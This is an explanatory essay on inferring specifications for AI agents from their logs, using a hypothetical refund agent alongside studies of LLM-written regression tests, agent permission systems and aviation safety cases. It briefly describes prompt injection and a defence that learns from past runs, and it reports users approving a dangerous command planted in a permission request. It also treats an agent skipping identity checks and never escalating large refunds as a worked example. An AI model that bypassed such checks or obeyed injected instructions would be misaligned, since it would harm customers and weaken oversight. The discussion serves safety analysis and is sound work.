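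Four of the five models agreed more with the requirement than with the library. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched the requirement in 88.9% of tests and the library in 85.9%. This three-point gap is close to the maximum of about four points, because the reference version and the library agreed in 95.8% of tests.

Ten bugs are too few to establish much, and the setting was favourable. Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after studying how the library's developers had fixed the bug, so they already knew the right answer. At the retailer, nobody has fixed the escalation tool or written down what it is for. Still, the result suggests that language models can follow a stated intention when they are given it without the code.

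### Tests that protect a fault

Regression tests record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. A wrong test can do more harm than a missing one, because it stays in the project and fails when somebody repairs the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often this happens.

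Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They injected faults into the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the change, the faulty code from after it and the differences between them, and wrote tests for the changed lines. It never saw the correct version. Running each test on both versions gives four possible outcomes:

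| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | Weak | Fault-enforcing |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | Fault-revealing | Invalid |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. The test is fault-enforcing because it passes while the fault is present and fails once someone removes it.

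Overall, 8.4% of the tests for Qiskit and 16.9% of those for SciPy and pandas enforced the injected fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others were weak or invalid, so they provided no useful evidence about the fault.

Part of this result follows from how such tools work, because they accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given. If that code is faulty, every accepted test is in the top row of the table, so it is either weak or fault-enforcing. A test that reveals the fault fails, so the tool either rewrites it until it passes or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues found fault-revealing tests only because they also kept the tests still failing after six attempts. Their counts imply that fault-enforcing tests made up 11% to 29% of those an ordinary tool would have accepted, depending on the project.

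The acceptance rule is only part of the explanation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis did not require tests to pass and asked the models to fix only compilation errors, but the models still wrote much worse tests when they saw the faulty code. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might recognise more faults, but under the usual acceptance rule the tool would discard the tests that reveal them, because those tests fail.

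Charoosaei and colleagues next followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests, along with the fault each one enforced, through the projects' later changes. Between 83% and 91% still accepted the fault at the end of the period studied. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests began to detect their fault, by accident, when other changes made the faulty code crash.

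The faults were artificial and often simple, so the percentages may differ for real bugs. The mechanism would be the same for the refund agent. If a coding assistant wrote regression tests for it today, one might require the agent to pay a $900 refund without involving a human. That test would pass until an engineer repaired the escalation tool. With no specification to consult, the engineer would have to work out whether the repair or the test was wrong, and might well undo the repair.

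### When use becomes permission

Computer security has an older example of behaviour becoming the rule. SELinux, a security layer for Linux, blocks operations that its policy does not allow and logs each refusal. The tool *audit2allow* reads these refusals and writes rules that would have allowed the operations. In one example from its manual, a program named myapp tried to open and read some configuration files, and the tool produces a rule that allows it.

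Mining a policy from refusals is stranger than mining one from ordinary logs, because every refusal records a conflict between a program's behaviour and the written policy. By default, the tool recommends allowing the behaviour. This is often right, because the policy's writers had not foreseen a new program and its requests are harmless. But a blocked break-in produces the same kind of log entry. The manual tells administrators to make sure the operations pose no security threat, and warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends.

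Other tools mine access rules from records of what people were allowed to do. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) compares the mined rules with the policy in force when the logs were made, and reports a perfect match. That is an excellent result for an organisation that has lost a good policy. But if the old policy had mistakenly let interns read salary records, rules that matched it perfectly would also let interns read them.

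Sparse logs create a different risk, that the inferred rules will be too permissive. *VEPA* (2026), a paper on learning policies from agents' traces, calls this a central concern when there is little evidence. For example, a log with a single $500 refund is consistent with both a $500 limit and no limit.

Using logs is particularly tempting for AI agents because there may be no policy at all. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whatever the task. No developer sets its permissions, and the only person involved is a user who types a request and may know nothing about security.

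Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that uses past sessions to fill this gap. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* explains that the command scans up to 50 recent sessions and counts the agent's tool calls. It suggests up to 20 calls that appeared at least three times and adds them to the project's list of calls that need no approval. It considers only calls that read data, and leaves out any that could run arbitrary code. This restriction matters more than the counting, and it does not come from the logs. Someone decided beforehand that frequent use justifies letting an agent read a file without asking, but not letting it delete one.

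*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's past runs to block attacks, so nobody has to write a policy. It records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an incoming email, and learns the patterns in earlier legitimate runs. It blocks actions that clearly fall outside those patterns and checks doubtful ones against known, trusted values. If doubt remains, a language model compares the action with what the user asked for. The system was tested on injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of benign runs.

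Past behaviour is a reasonable baseline here, because a hijacked agent usually does something it would not otherwise do. But a run counts as benign if no one has planted instructions in the data, whether or not anyone wanted the result. Sequeira and colleagues also assume that the user is trustworthy. The refund agent's users are customers, and an impostor can ask for a refund on someone else's order without planting any instructions. If the agent had paid such refunds in the past, the retailer could easily count those runs as legitimate, and the system would learn to allow more such refunds.

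### Uses that do not depend on correctness

Someone who wants to keep the mined rules can accept all of this and still argue that they are useful for detecting changes in behaviour. Suppose the retailer switches to a cheaper model and the share of refunds with an identity check falls from 94% to 70%. The retailer would want to know immediately, even if nobody can say whether 94% was right.

Rules mined from the old version of an agent can help detect whether a new version behaves differently. This evidence isn't circular, because a changed agent is less likely than an unchanged one to match the old logs. A pass supports the claim that the new version handles refunds much as the old one did, which is useful if the old version was satisfactory. Ma and Eisty recommend treating regression testing and checking against requirements as separate jobs. Liu and colleagues also relied on comparing new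 runs with old ones to catch attacks by a company's red team.

This works only if the old logs stay fixed. Suppose the retailer mines its rules again each month and investigates only if the share of checked refunds has fallen by more than five points since the previous month. If the share falls by four points a month, it will go from 94% to 46% in a year without triggering an investigation.

Improvements can also set off an alarm. Repairing the escalation tool would trigger the alarm for the rule "never escalate a refund" on the first day. The retailer would have to treat the alarm as a reason to investigate the change, not to reverse it.

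Mining also lets people read the agent's rules and object to them. Before the mining, nobody at the retailer knew that the agent never escalated anything. The head of customer service could spot the problem in seconds by reading the mined list, whereas reading 1,000 logs would take days. Drawing the rules from behaviour is an advantage here because the aim is to show people what the agent does.

The heading the retailer puts on the list affects whether people question what is in it. A new employee who reads the line about escalation under "What the agent did in these 1,000 runs" might ask whether the agent should behave that way. If the heading is "Requirements", the employee would probably leave the line alone, because it looks like a decision that someone senior has already made.

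### When people rely on the behaviour

Existing behaviour can also deserve some respect even if no one intended it. Suppose the retailer discovers that the 45 days in its code was a typing error and that everyone had meant 30. Some customers have already received refunds on day 40 and may have bought other things expecting the same treatment. The retailer has a good reason to honour 45 days for those purchases and to announce the change before applying it to new ones. This reason holds despite the typing error because it depends on what the customers reasonably expected, not on what the retailer intended.

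Customers' reliance on the 45-day limit affects how the retailer should make the change, but it doesn't make 45 days the right limit for next year. The specification could allow 30 days for purchases from 1 March and 45 days for earlier ones, which would protect customers who relied on the old limit without making the error permanent.

The strength of the reason depends on what customers had grounds to believe. The help page promised only 30 days. Someone who read it and was pleasantly surprised on day 40 has a weaker complaint than someone whom the agent told, in writing, that they had 45 days. The retailer can search the agent's messages to find out which happened, even though the logs can't establish what anyone intended.

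Some reliance deserves no weight. A thief who has noticed that no human reviews large refunds also relies on that, but the retailer doesn't owe the thief any notice before fixing the tool.

The people who benefit from a behaviour may also not be the people who bear its risks. The 60 customers who got refunds without an identity check probably liked the speed, but skipping checks can harm an account owner when someone else is using the account. That owner has never seen the agent skip a check and has had no chance to object, so the 60 customers' satisfaction can't count as the owner's consent.

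### When nobody has objected

Long acceptance is a different argument from reliance. If an agent has behaved the same way for two years without complaint, people may be content with it. The lack of complaints may be good evidence of that, but how good depends on whether someone would have noticed a fault and spoken up.

The earlier formula applies, with silence in place of a pass. Suppose again that the behaviour has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a fault would have had an 80% chance of drawing an objection by now, silence reduces the chance that the behaviour is wrong to about 2.2%. If nobody could have noticed a fault, the chance stays at 10%.

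A longer period without objections is better evidence that there is no fault only if it gives people new chances to notice one. Suppose there is an independent 10% chance each month that someone finds the fault and objects. If there is a fault, the chance that nobody objects for 24 months is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. After 24 months without an objection, the chance that there is a fault falls to about 0.9%. If the monthly chance of finding it is zero, two years without an objection are no better evidence than one day. People tend to treat long service as proof of safety anyway, as happened in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had flown for decades before a fire destroyed one in 2006.

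Charoosaei and colleagues' results show that even well-run projects can differ widely in how much trust unchallenged behaviour deserves. During the period they studied, the developers' own tests would have exposed 36.3% of the enforced faults in SciPy at some point, but only 6.1% in Qiskit, so unchallenged behaviour deserved more trust in SciPy. A passing test did not show that the behaviour was well established in either project. Where the comparison was possible, 99.8% of the faulty behaviours that the tests enforced had not existed before the pull request in question.

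Explicit approval can be almost as weak as silence as evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving without paying close attention "approval fatigue".

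Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people stop reading the requests.

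These numbers suggest that an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 10% of commands are dangerous and people always approve safe ones. If they refuse dangerous ones at the study's average rate, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 10% to 8.8%. After 50 requests, an approval lowers it only to 9.5%. A rule inferred from such approvals would mostly reflect people's habit of approving requests.

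Another Claude Code command gives the user more to consider. According to Anthropic's *Commands*, it drafts a set of entries about the user's working environment from the project and recent sessions, and the user reviews the whole draft before saving it. Reading one document is more like judging a plan than clicking through fifty requests, although a user can save it unread.

At the retailer, whether a lack of objections shows approval depends on who was checking. If the finance team reviews late refunds every month and has let those from days 31 to 45 pass, that is fairly good evidence that the longer limit is acceptable, at least to the finance team. The lack of objections to the 80 large refunds is weaker evidence. The only person likely to notice that they had never reached a human would be someone waiting for escalated cases, and that person would assume from an empty queue that there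 had been nothing to escalate that month.

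## How have older safety fields handled systems that arrived without requirements?

Aviation engineers faced the retailer's problem long before language models existed. They sometimes had working software, or a whole aircraft, without the documents that would justify trusting it. Civil authorities have let companies write missing software requirements afterwards, under supervision. In Britain, a manufacturer compiled a safety case for a type of military aircraft that had already flown for three decades. The safety case missed the fire risk that later destroyed one of the aircraft.

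### Requirements written after the code

Under DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aircraft software, system requirements lead to high-level software requirements, which lead to low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code. The standard lets companies use reverse engineering to regenerate missing or inadequate documents. Its successor, DO-178C, defines reverse engineering as developing higher-level software data from existing software data, according to Rierson's *Reverse Engineering*.

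The fullest study of the practice is *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016). They define reverse engineering by whether information flows from the code to the requirements, so requirements written after the code by people who haven't seen it don't count. This distinction seems right, since language models caught more faults when they wrote tests from a description without seeing the code.

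In ordinary development, programmers assume the requirements are right and change any code that departs from them. In reverse engineering, the requirements are written from the code before anyone knows whether the code is right. Comparing the two can show that the requirements describe the code faithfully, but not that the aircraft needs everything the code does, or that nothing is missing.

Several companies proposed to use reverse engineering, and in June 2003 a group of regulators, the Certification Authorities Software Team, set out its concerns in a position paper known as CAST-18. Romanski and colleagues list its objections, which include these:

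- The company's plans may describe only ordinary development, so regulators learn about the reverse engineering after most of the work is done.
- The new requirements may be so close to the code that they add nothing to it.
- There may be nobody available who knows what the code was for.
- Engineers may be unable to connect the new requirements to what the aircraft needs, which makes it hard to spot unwanted functions.
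- The software may be unstable and have no acceptable record of past use.

An example in the report shows how hard it can be to connect system requirements to software requirements. The system requirement is that reverse thrust must be inhibited if there is no weight on the wheels. The software requirement is to set REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when a certain bit in memory is zero. To check that the two agree, a reviewer has to know whether TRUE means "inhibited", whether zero means there is weight on the wheels, and how quickly the bit responds to events on the runway. Someone who assumes the software is right because it seems to work will just write down what it does. The software on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw also met its detailed requirements for weight on the wheels.

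### What the FAA study proposed

The FAA commissioned the study from Verocel, a company that produces certification evidence for existing software. Verocel (2009) announced that it would address the concerns in CAST-18. The resulting framework assigns seven roles, most of them familiar from ordinary development, such as writing requirements, verifying them and controlling versions.

The most important role is the subject matter expert, who knows how the finished product has to behave and can judge whether its actual behaviour is acceptable and safe for its intended use. Nobody needs to name this role in ordinary development, because the expert's knowledge goes into the requirements at the start. In reverse engineering the code comes first, so the plans have to list who will supply that knowledge. A complex system usually needs a team, because few people understand both the aircraft and the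 code.

The framework also sets conditions for starting and finishing each step. Its examples include these:

| Step | Before it starts | Before it counts as finished |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements from code | The code is under version control and meets a minimal coding standard | All code traces to a requirement, and an expert has taken part in the review |
| Expert review of high-level requirements | The requirements are under version control, with all other checks done and no open problem reports | Every requirement has a review record |

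The expert compares the requirements with what they know, perhaps with help from the specification of a similar product, and files a problem report for each discrepancy. Reviewers ask whether the code does enough, whether it does anything unnecessary, and whether the requirements describe it correctly.

The first of these questions can uncover behaviour missing from the code. For example, a programmer might handle only red and green signals when the system also needs amber. Requirements drawn from the code would also omit amber, but a good expert would immediately notice it was missing.

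Asking what is unnecessary helps catch leftover debugging code. Programmers often add temporary code to record a program's internal state while they look for a bug, and sometimes they forget to remove it. Ordinarily, a reviewer would notice that no requirement calls for it. In reverse engineering, someone may write a requirement for it, and someone else may write a test that it passes. Romanski and colleagues point out that the code then no longer looks like a leftover. They warn more generally that reverse engineering can conceal faults if people misuse the information.

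For the same reason, they would forbid requirements that merely restate the code. Tests based on such requirements "exercise only the implementation and not the expected behavior". The retailer would get the same circular evidence from testing its agent against its own logs. A requirement should show that its author understood the code's purpose, for instance by giving a reason.

In another example, engineers fitted an aircraft door with a faster computer and a more sensitive latch, and the latch closed again before the door could open. A programmer added a delay to hold the latch open for longer. The door worked, so the delay became a requirement, but nobody told the expert. The delay also kept current flowing for longer, which heated a wire and created a fire hazard. An engineer who wrote requirements from that code would have found the delay and could easily have guessed its purpose, but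 would have needed to know about the wire to find the hazard.

### The survey and the approved projects

Romanski and colleagues sent a survey to mailing lists with 3,995 entries, many of them probably duplicates, and 162 people answered the software version. About 30% were certifiers, and respondents averaged 16 years of software development experience. Forty percent had worked on at least one project that used reverse engineering. Eighteen percent of the certifiers said they rejected any such project, but developers reported that certifiers had initially rejected fewer than 5% of these projects, and only one never gained approval.

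Reverse engineering was common, and regulators usually accepted it, often after asking for changes to the plans. Their approval doesn't show that the software was safe, though. The survey asked engineers whether reverse-engineering projects had more problems than others. Of the 47 who answered, 27 saw no difference, 13 said more and seven said fewer. These answers are hard to interpret because the question didn't make clear whether it meant problems with the process or faults in the software.

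Across 13 projects, Verocel's engineers filed 2,064 reports of serious problems, 71% of which concerned the code. People found 77% of the problems by reading and thinking, mostly while writing requirements from the code. Tests and other automated checks found the other 23%. The code had already been informally tested, so explaining it seems to have exposed many faults that the earlier tests missed. A tool that derives rules from 1,000 logs doesn't require anyone to do that explaining.

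The study then compared the framework with two finished projects. One was a library that supports programs written in Ada. Regulators had approved it for the Boeing 787, for uses up to Level A, the most demanding level of DO-178B. Verocel wrote the low-level requirements from the code, and staff from AdaCore, which had developed the library, reviewed the results. The high-level requirements came from the Ada reference manual and a document describing which parts of the language the library supports, so this system had not really arrived without requirements. Even so, Verocel could not deduce from the code how precise the mathematical functions needed to be, only how precise they were.

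The other project involved two programmable chips for a military aircraft. The customer was supposed to supply the requirements and the design, and Verocel was supposed to test them. The requirements proved inadequate, so Verocel had to write detailed ones from the code and the specifications of the connected devices. Partway through, the customer's expert left and the replacement knew less about the system, so Verocel's engineers had to become experts themselves.

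Verocel's engineers also found a weakness that had not shown up in the working system. One signal was supposed to arrive slightly before another, but the design also accepted them if they arrived together. Temperature and small differences between components could shift the timing, so the engineers asked for a fixed margin. The customer was reluctant because everything worked in the laboratory, but Verocel refused to support the certification audits until the customer fixed the problem.

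These cases show that careful reverse engineering can work, but they are a weak test of the framework. Both were Verocel's own projects, both had already been accepted, and two of the report's three authors worked for Verocel. The framework drew partly on the company's experience, so it is no surprise that its projects mostly fitted. A better test would check whether the framework separates failed projects from successful ones. Even these two fell short in places, since Verocel's general plans omitted the use of subject matter experts and the plan for the chips omitted the switch to reverse engineering.

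### The Nimrod safety case

The RAF had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since around 1970. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

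Nimrod XV230 had a complete safety case for about a year and a half before it was destroyed. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned the safety case from the aircraft's original manufacturers. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, it took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry into the accident, explains in his speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that 40% of the risks were not closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed XV230. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay, where fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

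Haddon-Cave calls safety cases of this kind "archaeology", because writing them means digging through decades-old design and compliance documents. Those documents describe the aircraft its designers intended, but not its condition after 30 years of wear. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods could have described that condition, but none of them took part, and very few knew the safety case existed.

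The inquiry found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for so long. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task therefore became documenting that the aircraft was safe rather than looking for gaps in its safety. People who have already settled on the conclusion see an unresolved hazard as unfinished paperwork, not as a reason to ground the fleet. Because this process would have declared any aircraft safe, its conclusion provided no evidence about the Nimrod's safety.

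Even the aircraft's history did not support the assumption. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had been warning signs, but people had come to treat them as normal. The aircraft had also changed, and according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss. The Nimrod had therefore flown with all three flaws for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began in 2001, and the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s.

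The loss had causes besides the method. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, describes how budget cuts and constant reorganisation drew managers' attention away from safety. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and declining experience, but officials dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". A better-supported team might have done better with the same documents. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

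Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to "reverse engineer" the safety case an old system should have had at the start. They would begin with the hazards and current operations, and ask which risks need work now. Haddon-Cave also proposed the name "Risk Case", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe, and wanted front-line staff to have a major role in writing it. Britain's Military Aviation Authority now covers the failings of the Nimrod safety case in *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual for people who write safety cases.

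This advice conflicts less with the FAA study than it seems to. Verocel's engineers had to explain the code in front of them and report whatever made no sense. The Nimrod safety case mostly collected documents to support a conclusion that people already believed. Both efforts were retrospective, but only Verocel's engineers had to report problems as they went.

### Starting from people's goals

Another way to avoid copying old mistakes is to put the existing system aside and ask people what they want. Karper, Tamburri and colleagues (2026), in *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough*, tried this at a multinational energy company with more than 5,000 employees. The company wanted to replace its ageing software for reporting emissions and energy production in several countries. The researchers started from people's goals so that the new system wouldn't inherit behaviour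 that nobody needed any more.

They identified 14 stakeholders, including users, managers and technical staff. After interviews and a workshop to build agreement, they wrote 105 requirements. The stakeholders then answered three questions about each one: whether they understood it, whether it met a need, and whether the old system already did it. Karper and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

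| Question | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Do you understand the requirement? | 0.94 |
| Does it meet a need? | 0.90 |
| Does the current system already do it? | 0.45 |

People agreed about what they wanted, but for every requirement there was some disagreement about whether the old system already covered it. The company needed an answer to know which functions it could reuse and which it had to build.

The interviews also produced mostly new wishes and little about what the old system already did well. People tend to ask for what they lack, and may not mention something that has worked without trouble for years. By the end, the participants agreed that starting from goals had probably been a mistake. Karper and colleagues now recommend holding separate interviews about the existing and future systems, and comparing the answers with logs, documents and code.

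This was one project in one company, and some busy stakeholders missed steps. Saying "I understand this" is also weak evidence of understanding. Still, the retailer could easily run into the same problem. If it asked its managers what the refund agent should do, they might ask for faster refunds and better escalation but never mention the order lookup, because it has never failed. They might also disagree about whether the agent already escalates large refunds, which they could check in the logs within seconds.

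### Past use as evidence

Safety standards give some weight to a long record of use, but they attach conditions to it. ECSS (2011), a handbook from the European space standards body, lists reverse engineering and "product service history" among the techniques for qualifying software that a project wants to reuse, and describes what a file on that history should contain. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* accepts earlier experience with a company's development process if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced software for a certified product at the same or a higher level.

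*Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule for cars. The standard ISO 26262 requires a valid functional specification before a carmaker reuses software, but if the documents are incomplete, engineers may assess the design and the code instead. The paper's method helps with this by analysing a compiled program and grouping all the inputs that lead to the same output. Like Reversa, such a tool could find the retailer's 45-day limit but could not show whether anyone wanted it.

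Simple arithmetic shows how much a clean record is worth at best. Suppose that an agent causes some kind of harm in a share *p* of its runs, independently each time. The chance of *n* runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 harmless runs, the retailer could be 95% confident that the rate of harm was below about 0.3%. If it pays 100,000 refunds a year, that still allows for up to about 300 harmful ones. The calculation assumes that future customers resemble past ones and that someone would have noticed any harm. Nobody has checked whether any of the 60 unverified refunds went to an impostor, so the retailer doesn't know that its record is clean. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called it a "big mistake" to believe that 30 years of safe flying had made the Nimrod safe.

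### What carries over to agents

The retailer could copy much of the FAA framework. Before anyone writes a rule, it could save a fixed version of the prompt, the tools and their settings. It could then name an expert to judge each rule, and file a problem report whenever a rule makes no sense. It could also learn from the Nimrod inquiry to ask how a refund might go wrong before collecting evidence that refunds go right, and to talk to the staff who deal with angry customers.

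Tracing behaviour back to code is harder. An engineer can trace the 45-day limit to a line in the refund tool. But when the agent skips an identity check, the decision probably comes from the language model, which has no line of code to match to a requirement. Verocel's engineers found most of their problems by reading and explaining the material they had, and nobody can yet read a language model that way.

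Testing changes too, because an agent can behave differently each time it gets the same request. Suppose the agent skips the identity check at random in 6% of runs. A single test would miss the problem 94% of the time, but running the same test 50 times would cut the chance of missing it to about 4.5%. Catching rarer failures would take many more runs, and a cautious retailer would have to repeat the tests for every important kind of request.

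A provider may also update the model while the retailer's own code stays the same. The old logs are then at least partly out of date. The Nimrod's record had a similar weakness because the aircraft was modified over the years, but an agent can change far more often. Romanski and colleagues advise engineers to stop reverse engineering if a product is unstable, because each change means redoing some of the work. If the retailer edits its prompt every week, it may never finish describing the agent's behaviour in detail.

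An agent has usually been in use for only a short time, though it may have completed many runs. A busy refund agent could complete 1,000 runs in a few days. Those runs would be enough to show how it handles an ordinary week, but they would include no Christmas returns, no product recall and perhaps no organised fraud. Rules about results, such as which refunds need a human, are more likely to survive a change of model or prompt than rules about the exact order of tool calls.

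## How can an inferred specification be checked against something other than the agent?

Mining the refund agent's logs gave the retailer three rules: look up the order before refunding, verify identity before refunding, and never escalate a refund. For each rule, the retailer needs to know whether the agent follows it and whether anyone wants it to. The agent always looked up the order, which the retailer probably wants, but it also never escalated a refund, which the retailer probably doesn't want. It skipped the identity check 60 times, so it doesn't always follow that rule, though the retailer may well want it to.

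Many tools check only whether the system obeys an inferred rule, and discard the rule if it doesn't. But a fault is a case where the system breaks a rule that people want, so these tools discard the rules that would expose the system's faults.

*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) suggests that those discarded rules help tests catch bugs. In 450 attempts, an agent wrote a specification for faulty code and then wrote tests from that specification. The specification included the exact rule that the code broke in 275 attempts, and the tests caught the bug in 54.9% of these, compared with 19.4% of the other 175. The gap may partly reflect that obvious bugs are easier both to describe and to catch. Still, a filter that compared each specification with the faulty code would have flagged the helpful rule for removal.

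### Searching for exceptions

A filter of this kind works better if it actively searches for exceptions instead of relying only on those in the logs. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (Kang and Lo, 2021) describes DICE, a tool that does this for software libraries. DICE runs some tests and mines rules about the order of calls from the traces. To find new tests that break those rules, it then changes and recombines existing tests over many generations, keeping the ones that come closest to breaking each rule. When a test breaks a rule, DICE drops the rule and uses the new trace to build a more accurate state machine.

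Kang and Lo describe the new traces as "uncommon, but correct, usage patterns" of the library. Assuming the traces are correct is reasonable for a mature library, but not for the refund agent. A search like this would soon produce a refund without an identity check, and the tool would treat it as correct and drop the identity rule. The search might also usefully find an odd request that makes the agent skip the order lookup. But it could never find an escalation while the escalation tool is broken, so the rule "Never escalate a refund" would remain and look better established than before.

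Language models can also write the tests. In *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples*, Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues (2026) used model-written tests to look for counterexamples to rules that the tool SpecFuzzer had inferred. The tests eliminated at most 11.68% of the invalid rules. Feeding the counterexamples back into the inference raised precision, the share of inferred rules that match the benchmark's reference rules, by up to 7%. Recall, the share of reference rules that the tool found, did not fall. This is expected if the benchmark programs are correct, because a correct program can't provide a counterexample to a correct rule.

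Passing the existing tests is weaker evidence for a rule than it may seem. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) used a fuzzer, which runs code on large numbers of generated inputs, to try to break candidate rules that had all passed their project's own tests. The fuzzer rejected 0.4% of the rules for one project and 8.0% for another with less thorough tests.

In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a program's tests and records of what the program did during them, but not its source code, and had the model write a specification. In one example, a test checked that a deposit increased an account's balance, and the records showed that a checksum changed too. The specification covered both, so checking the program against it would reveal if a later code change stopped the checksum from updating,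 which the test would miss.

A separate tool then checked each specification against the recorded runs and against the hidden code, following loops for up to five rounds. The method generated and validated specifications for 11 of 22 small programming tasks. Nine failed because the specification used features the tool didn't support, and on the other two the method ran out of attempts.

Liu, Müller and colleagues treat the code as the reference, and they call a specification that passes a validated candidate, not a complete specification. Let B(code) be everything the code can do within the limits of the check, and B(spec) everything the specification allows. The comparison with the code requires that:

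B(code) \ B(spec) = ∅

The check requires that the code do nothing the specification forbids. Let B(want) be everything people want to allow. If the code has a fault within those limits, it does something people don't want to allow, so B(code) \ B(want) is not empty. A specification that allowed exactly what people want would therefore fail the check, and the tool would prompt the model to rewrite the specification.

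### Specifications that pass but are still wrong

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code satisfies a specification for every permitted input. Even when the code is right, a specification can pass this check by requiring very little. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) gives the example of a function that switches letters between upper and lower case. A language model wrote a specification that passed the verifier but required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The specification also banned digits as inputs, although the function handles them correctly.

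Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness, a set of four measures, to reveal such problems. It takes inputs and outputs from a program known to be correct, then makes wrong outputs by altering the correct ones, for instance by adding a small amount to a number. Two of the measures, correctness and completeness, resemble those of Endres and colleagues but use altered outputs instead of faulty programs. Correctness is the share of correct outputs that the specification accepts, and completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rejects. The other two measures apply the same idea to valid and invalid inputs. A specification counts as meaningfully verified if it passes the verifier and scores at least 0.5 on both output measures.

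The biggest drop was for Houdini, an older tool that starts with many candidate rules and deletes every one that the verifier disproves. On one benchmark, about 86% of its specifications passed the verifier, but only 2% were meaningfully verified. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 54% and 0%. The rules left after deletion were mostly trivial. For SpecGen, a method based on language models, the figures were 54% and 24% on the easier benchmark. VeriAct, the paper's own system, shows these scores to a language model so it can revise its specification. Compared with the best earlier prompts, this raised the share of meaningfully verified specifications by 5 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 12 on the harder one.

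Spec-Harness needs outputs that are known to be correct, and the retailer doesn't have any. If the retailer treated all 1,000 logs as correct and created the altered runs by adding an escalation to each, the rule "never escalate a refund" would accept every log and reject every altered run, scoring 1 on both measures. The identity rule would score only 0.94 for correctness because of the 60 exceptions. If a person supplied even one correct run in which a $900 request goes to a human, "never escalate" would no longer score 1 for correctness, because it would reject that run.

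People can also supply runs that a specification ought to reject. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses statements that should be impossible to prove. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several specifications for the same code that all passed the verifier, but these statements showed that some were too weak. The retailer could write a run in which the agent looks up an order and pays an impostor without checking identity. The two rules with 100% support, "look up the order" and "never escalate", both allow that run, so they are too weak even together.

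### Contradictions and unused parts

The system itself may contain information about what people wanted, if different people built different parts of it. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues inferred programmers' beliefs from code and looked for contradictions. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer (the address of some data) was null, meaning it pointed to nothing, and if it was, the next line tried to read data from that address. Since the check only makes sense if the pointer might be null and the read only makes sense if it isn't, at least one of the two lines must be wrong. Anyone can see this without knowing what the driver is for.

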